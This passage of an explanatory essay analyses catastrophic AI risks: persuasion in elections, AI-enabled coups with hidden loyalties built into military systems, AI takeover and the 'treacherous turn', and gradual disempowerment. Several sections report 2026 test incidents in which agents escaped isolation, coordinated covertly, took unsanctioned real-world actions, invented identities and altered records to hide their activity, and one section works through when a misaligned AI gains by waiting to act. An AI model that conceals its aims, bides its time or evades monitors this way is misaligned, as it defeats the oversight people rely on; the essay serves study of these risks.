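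On real forums, people also read opposing views and moderators remove accounts. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about the effect of either, because each participant talked to one partner in private. They support the claim that AI can write convincing arguments, but it is much less certain how far a false majority would sway a real community. Measured costs and audiences support the sceptics, but those measurements are for a different method of persuasion.

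### Would it amount to a catastrophe?

Losing an election is normal in a democracy, and the losers can usually try again a few years later. If AI persuasion decided the result, voters would have good reason to be angry, especially if the claims were false or the personas fake. The harm could be serious without being a catastrophe like a devastating epidemic or a weeks-long national blackout.

AI persuasion does harm by degrees, but a manipulated election would become a catastrophe only if later steps also succeeded. The winner might start a war, or use the office to seize power unlawfully and make sure that nobody could vote them out. Either would require further decisions by the winner and the cooperation of officials, soldiers or legislators, any of whom might refuse. Suppose that AI raises a dangerous candidate's chance of winning from 25% to 37%, that such a winner has a 5% chance of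 trying to abolish free elections, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. AI persuasion has then added about 0.06 percentage points to the chance of losing free elections. These numbers are invented, and the last two could be many times higher in a country with weak courts and an army loyal to the winner.

Mass persuasion can damage public trust even if no campaign achieves its aim. If people learn that many of the voices around them are fake, they may start to doubt real majorities too, and each exposed swarm of fake voices could add a little to that doubt. This harm builds up gradually over years, and it matters most if it leaves people less able to notice and correct other problems.

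Persuasion could also push another danger over its threshold. Whether an outbreak dies out or keeps spreading may depend on how many people follow advice to stay at home. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list compliance with public-health policy among the high-stakes decisions on which AI's persuasiveness still needs testing. Raising the number of new infections per case from 0.9 to 1.1 is an increase of more than a fifth, and persuasion effects that shrink to a couple of points within a year are probably too small to cause it. If the number were already 0.99, a much smaller increase would take it past the threshold of 1.

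## Seizing a state with AI help

A politician who wins office through persuasion can't abolish elections alone. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out the orders, and judges have to allow it. Someone who seizes power by force needs much the same people. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that need, and with it one of the main obstacles to dictatorship.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answer only to the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into their systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could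 keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to seize power.

### The conditions an AI-enabled coup must meet

These scenarios imply five conditions, all of which must hold for a seizure to succeed. Plotters can, however, meet most of them in more than one way.

| Condition | Alternative ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| Capable AI systems serve the plotters | Official command, hidden loyalties or exclusive access |
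| The plotters have enough force | Military robots, hacked weapons, weapons of their own or soldiers who join them |
| Nobody stops the preparations | Secrecy, or legal authority that makes them look normal |
| Rival forces don't defeat the attempt | Surprise, sabotage or surrender |
| The country can still be governed afterwards | AI administrators, or officials who stay at their desks |

The third condition has the fewest substitutes, because building an army of machines takes time and many people would see some part of it. A head of state has an advantage, because buying military AI is ordinary for a government and the same purchase could provide control of the systems, the force and the cover. If each of the five conditions independently had a 50% chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. The chance could be far higher for a head of state who already commanded such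 an army, since meeting one condition would make the others much more likely to be met.

### Coup attempts since 1950

Conventional coups are the closest thing to a historical test. Powell and Thyne still update the data set they published in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive, and call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

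About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts in these data, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded, and Noon Post gives a total of 492. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the total will change. The success rate is less likely to change much, since even 53 more failures with no more successes would only lower it to 45%. The Cline Center's separate *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41%.

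These figures can't show that coups are all-or-nothing, because researchers recorded each attempt as either a success or a failure. They don't show how easy it is to overthrow a government, either. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of being hanged, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. In the simplest version, a plotter who would gain G from success and lose L from failure acts once the probability of success p satisfies

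pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equally large, the plotter acts once p, the chance of success, passes one half. If AI made coups easier everywhere, more plotters would reach that point and there would be more coups, but about half would still succeed. The danger could therefore grow while the success rate stayed steady. Capozza notes that the rate has barely changed even as attempts have become much rarer.

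The record also leaves out cases where a president cancels elections and rules by force, which is where AI might help most. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup covers only attempts to unseat the sitting executive.

### Why support tips

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* explains how a small group can take over an army much larger than itself. Singh interviewed officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. According to Orbach's review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of them said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Each officer therefore tried to guess what the others would do.

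Suppose that each officer joins a coup if the share of the army they expect to join is above a personal minimum, and that these minimums follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone expects 40% to join, only 25% are willing. Once that becomes known, only 5% are willing, and soon nearly everyone has dropped out. If the same officers, with the same opinions of the government, expect 60% to join, then 75% are willing, then 95%, and soon nearly the whole army has joined.

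This is why plotters rush to the television station and announce that they have already won. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that such claims are usually premature and are meant to come true by being believed. The same reasoning helps explain why generals succeed more often than junior officers, who have less influence over what the rest of the army believes. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's allies convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

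Expectations about who will win don't fully explain how coups turn out. Orbach points to Japan in February 1936, when more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and support for it collapsed because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine. Seizing a broadcaster no longer decides the outcome either. Turkish rebels seized a major television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an iPhone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. In Niger, according to cash.ch's *Russlands Africa Corps hilft Niger bei Soldaten-Aufstand* (2026), mutineers held the state television building for a time and still lost.

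AI forces that obeyed the plotters would change the calculation because they would join regardless of what they expected others to do. Suppose these machines make up 20% of the army in the example, and the officers at first expect nobody else to join. A few officers join, and the coup stalls with about 23% of the army. If the machines make up 25%, their support brings in enough officers to persuade others, and the coup spreads until almost everyone has joined. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how plotters might succeed without replacing most of an army, if they had enough machines to make the remaining humans expect them to win.

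Machines in the army can also protect a government, by the same arithmetic. If 25% of the army were machines that refused every unlawful order, support for the coup would collapse even if every officer initially expected it to succeed. The example also leaves out the possibility that human soldiers would unite against an attack by machines, whatever the odds.

### What a failed coup does

A failed coup doesn't give the plotters partial control of the state, but it can still do a lot of harm. In Niger, soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the airport and an air base on the night of 28 August 2026. State media reported hundreds of disaffected soldiers and hours of fighting, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Regime will nach Meuterei Militärstützpunkt wieder unter Kontrolle gebracht haben* (2026) reports that several mutineers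 died and that state television showed dozens under arrest.

*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, describes Singh's finding that coups are rarely bloody because officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, so they surrender or change sides once they expect to lose. This reason to stop would not apply to machines, so an AI-enabled coup that failed might kill many more people than a conventional one.

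Much of a coup's economic damage seems to depend on whether it succeeds. Tucker and Aya (2026), in *Political Fragility*, estimate that coups can cut economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by around five points in total over the next five years. Bjørnskov (2022), in *Coups and Economic Crises*, compared successful and failed attempts using data on more than 1,200 economic crises and found that successful coups were the main cause of coup-related crises.

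Even a coup that fails completely can concentrate political power, which is part of what people fear from a successful one. After the Turkish attempt in 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and ruled under a state of emergency for two years. During that time, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that gave much more power to the president, whom the plotters had tried to remove.

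It's less clear whether a failed coup makes the next one more or less likely. Little (2017) argues in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* that a regime that survives an attempt has shown its strength, so officers may hold back however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to do the same. But their unhappiness may also grow. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou describes a junta that took power in 2023 promising security, concentrated power in its leader and then lost ground to insurgents. The junior officers and frontline soldiers who suffered the losses had little say in how the war was fought, and some of them allegedly took part in the August attempt. A ruler with an army of obedient AI systems would not have this problem, because the systems would have no grievances to act on.

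### Taking power by degrees

Hugo Chávez tried both routes to power. In 1992 he led a failed coup in Venezuela. Singh argues that it failed partly because the plotters sent out a garbled message. In 1998 he won a presidential election. A new constitution followed in 1999, his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court and filled the new seats in 2004, and a referendum ended term limits in 2009. Unlike the coup, which gained him no office, each of these later steps left him with more power even if he got no further.

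Gradual consolidation of power therefore causes harm by degrees. A leader who captures the courts but not the press has already done serious damage, and people who lose a case before a biased judge suffer whether or not the country ever becomes a dictatorship. Opponents also have time to respond. In Poland, the Law and Justice party brought the courts under much greater political control after 2015, then lost power in the 2023 election. Its successors could then try to reverse the changes, though they found many hard to undo, partly because the president could block their laws.

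This route also has a threshold, reached when a leader can no longer lose an election. Voters have then lost the easiest way to reverse the earlier steps. A country may cross this threshold without anyone noticing, because doing so doesn't require soldiers in the streets or even a broken law.

AI could speed up the consolidation of power by replacing people who might refuse to take part. Suppose that jailing an opposition leader on false charges requires ten officials to cooperate, and that each has an 80% chance of cooperating if all the others do. The order then succeeds 11% of the time. Replacing one official with an AI system that always complies raises this to 13%, replacing five raises it to 33%, and replacing all ten makes success certain. Each replacement multiplies the chance of success by 1.25, but the early ones add so little that they could pass for ordinary cost-cutting.

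A gradual takeover can also follow a sudden coup. General Tchiani took power in Niger in a day in 2023 and then spent years consolidating it, according to allAfrica. He made himself transitional president until at least 2030, the regime dissolved the political parties, and officers with personal ties to him moved into sensitive posts. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Coups and Constitutional Change*, find a 42% chance that a successful coup leads to a new constitution. Even when the seizure is all-or-nothing, the harm afterwards depends on how far the new rulers go.

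### Hardware, rivals and reliability

Opponents could disrupt an AI-assisted coup by cutting a cable or refusing to repair a robot, because AI systems need data centres, electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them. This is a more serious problem for a company executive who has secretly made somebody else's drones loyal to him than for a head of state, who may already control the sites and the police guarding them. Some weapons could also run on their own computers for long enough to win. But capable software can't seize a capital without machines that can act there, and today's armies still rely on people for most of their work. The danger therefore depends on how many robots and autonomous weapons a country has deployed, as well as on how capable its AI models are.

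Rival institutions such as courts, regional governments, other AI companies and foreign armies could also resist a takeover. In late 2025, according to ADF Magazine, a coup in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened. allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026) reports that Niger's presidential guard retook an air base with help from a Russian paramilitary force that used drones. In both cases, outside forces with their own chain of command helped defeat the plotters.

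Davidson and colleagues answer that if the plotters had exclusive access to much stronger AI, their rivals might be unable to resist. This argument is more convincing the larger the lead. The British official Peter Haigh forecasts that freely downloadable models will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, which suggests a lead over the public of about a year at most in hacking. But a company could keep a much better model secret, and plotters would need their advantage for only a few days.

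The hardest objection to answer is that AI may not be reliable enough for a coup. Plotters get one chance, and they may be killed if they fail. Even the later version of Claude Mythos Preview failed four times in ten to complete an attack on an undefended test network, and a coup would involve opponents, physical machines and situations that nobody had rehearsed. Plotters could wait for better systems, as Capozza's argument suggests they would. They could also run simulations, but testing an AI's hidden loyalty under realistic conditions risks exposing it.

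Plotters who wait still have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters who hand the work to AI can't easily also use humans to keep it under control. The AI has replaced the soldiers and officials who might have noticed something wrong. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take power itself.

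## AI systems taking control from humans

An AI system might have aims that nobody meant to give it, and it could try to take power without any human planning it. Researchers call the general danger *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. An AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity.

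Takeover looks more all-or-nothing than any other route, since people can switch off a system that tries and fails but not one that succeeds. The number of steps is part of the reason, but a capable system might also choose when to act.

### What a takeover would need

To take control from humans, an AI system needs at least four things: the capability to overcome human opposition, a motive to try, an opportunity to act, and enough strength to keep control once people fight back. Even a highly capable system won't take over if it doesn't seek power or can't reach anything important.

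The usual argument for why an AI system might seek control is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system might pursue them even if it didn't value them for their own sake. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that this could happen but say it depends on the system and its constraints, so the argument doesn't show that every capable AI must seek power.

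Any one of several paths could give an AI system the capability to take control, and the same is true of the opportunity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) lists many ways a system might gain power. It could get computing power by hacking, renting or buying computers, and human help through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. It could also rely mostly on peaceful means, such as selling useful services.

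But Carlsmith thinks that getting power is much harder than seeking it. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations with the best technology, including trustworthy AI systems. Developing new weapons or factories would take time, and people might notice. The system would also have to hack through the defences of its time, which may be better than today's.

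### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must get a dangerously capable AI right on the "first critical try", because a failure at that level would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He and Nate Soares develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can find and correct faults while AI systems are too weak to take control from humans, but that a system must already be safe by the time it is strong enough to do so. All the testing therefore happens under different conditions from those in which the result matters. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

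Unlike a probe, a capable AI might behave well in tests because it has worked out that engineers are watching. The comparison leaves out this difficulty, but it also leaves out a source of hope. People facing a dangerous AI might have help from other AI systems that they had good reason to trust, whereas engineers can't send a second probe to rescue the first.

There may also be more than one critical try. If companies build ten systems strong enough to take over, and each independently has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60%. Success with the first would give people some evidence about the second, but they would still need to get the second right.

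### Waiting until success is likely

Suppose a system's aims conflict with those of its developers, and it can predict that they would retrain or delete it if they found out, but it is not yet strong enough to stop them. If it behaves well, they will keep running it and will probably give it more access, which will improve its chances of taking control. It therefore cooperates until it expects an attempt to succeed. Researchers call the change from cooperating to trying to take control a *treacherous turn*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this as a system appearing aligned in training and revealing different priorities once it is deployed and capable enough.

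The coup plotters in Capozza's argument wait until their chances justify the risk. An AI that expects its chances to improve has a further reason to wait. Let p₁ be its chance of success now, p₂ its chance later, and d the chance that people discover or replace it in the meantime. If failure, discovery and replacement would all be equally bad for its aims, waiting is better when

(1 − d)p₂ > p₁

With a 60% chance now and a 90% chance next year, it should wait as long as d is below one third.

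Such waiting can make smooth progress look like a sudden disaster. For example, ten successive models might all seek power, with chances of success that rise evenly from 0% for the first to 90% for the tenth. If each made one attempt as soon as it arrived, people would see between three and four failures, on average, before an attempt succeeded. They would probably respond to the early failures, which would make later success less likely. If each model instead waited for a 90% chance, people would see no attempt until the tenth model's, which would probably succeed. The models are equally capable in both cases, so the disaster is sudden only because of when they choose to act.

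Carlsmith describes how AI systems already in use might behave well for a long time because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk of detection. That could change if other AI systems disrupt society enough to make cooperation less rewarding. One system's attempt to gain power might then set off others, much as the first officers to join a coup can bring in the rest.

Waiting is also risky for the AI. Companies replace their models often, so a system that expects to be retired within months has little reason to hold back, unless it expects its successor to share its aims. A rival AI might act first. The system must also conceal its aims everywhere it runs. If it revealed them in one conversation in a million, it would do so about a thousand times in a billion, and people would need to recognise only a few of those. The argument for waiting is strongest for a system that is patient,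 secretive and confident about the future. Less capable systems may lack one or more of these traits.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

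| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
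| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Fairly small changes in the probabilities he gave his premises could account for this, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%.

The fourth and fifth premises allow for harm by degrees, because an attempt at takeover that fell short could still do a great deal of harm, though not the irreversible harm that defines a takeover. On Carlsmith's original numbers, there is a 14% chance that AI systems seeking power cause at least a trillion dollars of damage, but in 60% of those cases humanity does not permanently lose power. That leaves an 8% chance of such damage without a complete takeover, compared with a 5% chance of a complete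 one. A trillion dollars is about 15 times what Anterola and colleagues estimated that AI would add to a year's cybercrime losses.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls the 5% figure "much too low". He objects partly to the method of splitting a claim into stages, which can bias the final probability downwards because people are reluctant to give any single stage a probability near 100%. If the right probability at each of six stages is 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously answers 70% each time gets 12%. People may also forget to take full account of the earlier stages when they judge later ones. If companies have already released dangerous systems despite strong reasons not to, we should expect less from their response to the first disasters. A list of stages can also omit other routes to the same outcome.

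Carlsmith accepted some of this in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. But he didn't think people should stop splitting claims into parts, because a claim left whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms, so that readers could check whether their answers changed.

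Splitting the argument into stages cannot by itself explain the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Soares's estimate was at least 77%, from an 85% chance that people build such systems in time, a 95% chance that making them safe is hard, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if both are true. Carlsmith's other four premises, which roughly correspond to Soares's final 95%, multiply to about 20%. Once dangerous systems exist, Soares expects society to respond incompetently even to clear warnings, whereas Carlsmith thinks people could well contain the damage.

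### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the opposite end and ask what could save humanity. They consider four protections. Building extremely powerful AI may prove too hard, or humanity may ban it. If people do build it, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that has such goals. Only if all four protections fail is humanity destroyed, so

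P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

where sᵢ is the chance that a protection works given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several sets of beliefs.

| Outlook | Too hard to build | Ban | Safe goals | Detection and disabling | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
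| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance that any one protection fails is nine times the strong optimist's, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think each protection faces problems too serious to justify the strong optimist's numbers, and conclude that the risk of destruction is probably at least 5%. Even someone who sees an 80% chance that powerful AI never arrives must be at least 75% confident that one or both of the last two protections will work to put the risk below 5%.

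These estimates are hard to compare directly with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. They also count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI systems rule and people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

Both methods, however, multiply the probabilities of the conditions for disaster. An uninformed person who answered 50% to every question would get a 1.6% risk from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from the four protections. Soares thinks that survival requires several things to go right. If it required four, each with a 50% chance, the same person would put the risk at 94%. The estimate therefore depends on whether one working protection is enough to prevent disaster.

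Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the last protection, detection, has to succeed only once. It has to work for every dangerous system, for as long as such systems exist. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. So a protection that appears once in the formula may have to succeed many times in practice. The same is true of a ban, which countries would have to keep enforcing.

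The method may also overstate the risk. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every future in which humanity survives. For instance, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an unusual form of the fourth protection, but a reader who doesn't think of it will leave it out of the estimate. An estimate made in stages will therefore be too high if it omits a route to safety, just as it will be too low if it omits a route to disaster.

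Fear of punishment might also keep AI systems from harming people, as it can keep states from attacking each other. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. This fits the argument about waiting, because deterrence could keep a system cooperative while it was weak but would fade as its chance of winning rose.

### Degrees of loss of control

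People can lose control of an AI system without losing control of everything. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. Grey and Segerie use a similar scale for AI risks in general, from harm to particular people or places, through catastrophes that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, to losses from which humanity could never fully recover.

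Carlsmith considers an intermediate outcome in which humans share power with AI systems they can't remove. For example, a system might have made so many copies of itself that people could destroy them only by shutting down the internet, and people might decide to live with it instead. He doubts that such an arrangement would last, because a system with long-term aims would have reason to keep increasing its share of power. If he is right, partial loss of control would be a stage on the way to takeover.

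Two incidents from July 2026 fall near the bottom of these scales. In one, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

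The other incident happened at AISI, whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted simulated hacking challenges with internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

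In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software and invented identities to win approval for it. When someone challenged the agent, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

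AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters and had not told the models to leave real people alone. A mistake in the instructions for some runs also led agents to conclude wrongly that they had to go outside the challenge to solve it. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

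### Small takeovers, warnings or something else?

Neither incident was a takeover that stopped halfway. The AISI agents were trying to finish an assigned task, and there is no sign that they wanted lasting power. As in ordinary hacking, more success would have meant more harm to the software's users, but it would not have brought the agents much closer to controlling a country.

The incidents are relevant to some of the conditions for a takeover. They support the argument about motive, since agents sought unauthorized access as a means to another goal. They also show large numbers of agents working together, and one agent hiding what it had done. A system that waited for years would need the same kind of skill at concealment, but at a much higher level.

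These incidents are less informative about whether AI systems will wait for a good opportunity to act. The agents acted while their chances were poor, and people caught them, which is evidence that some current systems don't wait. But a patient system would have left no incident to investigate, so incident counts would miss it, and these cases cannot show that no such system exists.

### Will weaker systems fail first?

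The main reply to the first-critical-try argument is that some AI systems will try to take control too early, because they are impatient or misjudge their chances, and that people will learn from the results. Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures will grow more serious, with AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and that humans will still contain them. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans that had seemed impossible before. Nuclear accidents similarly contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

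A useful warning has to come from a system capable enough to do something alarming but not capable enough to take control, and Soares thinks that band of capability is narrow. Suppose that, on some scale, systems can cause an alarming disaster above a capability of 60 and become unstoppable at 80. If each new model improves by 5, about four models will fall within the band. If each improves by 30, there is a one-in-three chance that none will. In AISI's hardened range, one model failed every time and a later one succeeded every time, with nothing in between. The number of warnings people get may depend as much on the size of the improvement between models as on the dangers. Carlsmith also regards very rapid progress as one of the main ways correction could fail.

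People must also act on a warning. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban on more powerful AI, but the small accidents that are likely to happen are unlikely to persuade anyone, and larger ones, which would be more persuasive, are less likely. The public must also be able to see that AI caused the accident, and that developers couldn't have prevented it with a simple fix. The AISI incident was small, and a simple fix could have prevented it. AISI responded by tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, which are sensible fixes for a testing problem but do nothing to limit what companies build. Even a great deal of harm may not lead to a ban, since cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them.

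Safety measures that prevent disasters can also remove the warnings those disasters would have given. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing happens, nobody restricts development, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They suggest putting more effort into making use of accidents and near-accidents, but don't claim that people should let any particular accident happen. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that going further would be morally problematic, because a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster would be using its victims as a means to protect other people.

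Correcting each failure by training away the observed behaviour may also leave systems that still have the underlying aim but no longer act on it where people can see. Developers could then mistake a fall in incidents for progress. To tell whether the aim was gone, they would need a way to examine a system's aims that did not depend on seeing it misbehave.

### From control to extinction

Human extinction would require further steps after an AI takeover. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and two colleagues examined whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed. According to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread out. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could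 eventually restore the species.

The researchers concluded that human extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear weapons, some people would probably survive. The researchers could not rule out extinction from engineered disease or from extreme, deliberate warming of the climate, but an AI would have to overcome major obstacles to cause either, and neither could happen by accident.

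Vermeer's team found that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose for long enough, and keep operating after society collapsed so that it could kill the remaining survivors. Extinction is thus even more clearly all-or-nothing than takeover, but an attempt that left some survivors could still be the worst disaster in history.

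Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked and use people to carry out its plans. Permanent control would let it retry failed steps in an attack chain without limit. If it had a 1% chance of causing extinction in each century, it would almost certainly succeed within 100,000 years. Physical obstacles would then delay extinction but not prevent it, so gaining lasting control would be the bottleneck.

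That reply is persuasive only if the AI's control is permanent and it aims to eliminate people. Vermeer's obstacles still matter before control becomes permanent, while humans can resist, and an AI with secure control might have no reason to kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on a separate argument for each such step. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that it could end civilisation, and the end of civilisation would not by itself mean extinction.

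They also count permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe, even if everyone survives in comfort. This loss need not begin with an attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) analyses sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and the gradual kind does not require any AI system to wait for the right moment to attack.

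## Slow loss of human influence and accumulating harm

A government might let AI systems assess benefit claims one year, draft regulations the next and plan the budget a few years later. This requires no attack, and each step may improve the service. But voters and officials decide a little less each time, so they lose influence gradually, at least at first. This loss becomes a catastrophe if people can no longer take back control of these decisions.

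Other harms from AI, such as fraud, unemployment and distrust, could also build up. A society might cope with each one and still become too weak to survive a shock it would once have absorbed.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. *Decisive risk* is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an extremely capable AI system, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *Accumulative risk* is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

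Her main example is set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into homes' connected devices. People censor themselves because they expect to be watched, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Civilisation is destroyed because the harms make each other worse, though none would have destroyed it alone.

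The scenario doesn't show how much the earlier damage contributed, because the trigger is so large. Blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. By comparison, the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid cut off power for only a few hours. A better example would be a society that collapses after a modest shock of a kind it had survived before.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly around the world, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

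### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that needs neither a trigger nor a power-seeking AI system. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to run. AI could remove that need.

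In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Most people have money to spend because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. If AI did the work more cheaply, that income would go mainly to the AI's owners, and companies would have less reason to make things for everyone else.

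States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has encouraged rulers to pay for schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably, and most are not in abject poverty, but they have little say in how their countries are run.

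That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because automated industries outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how few people were left to believe it.

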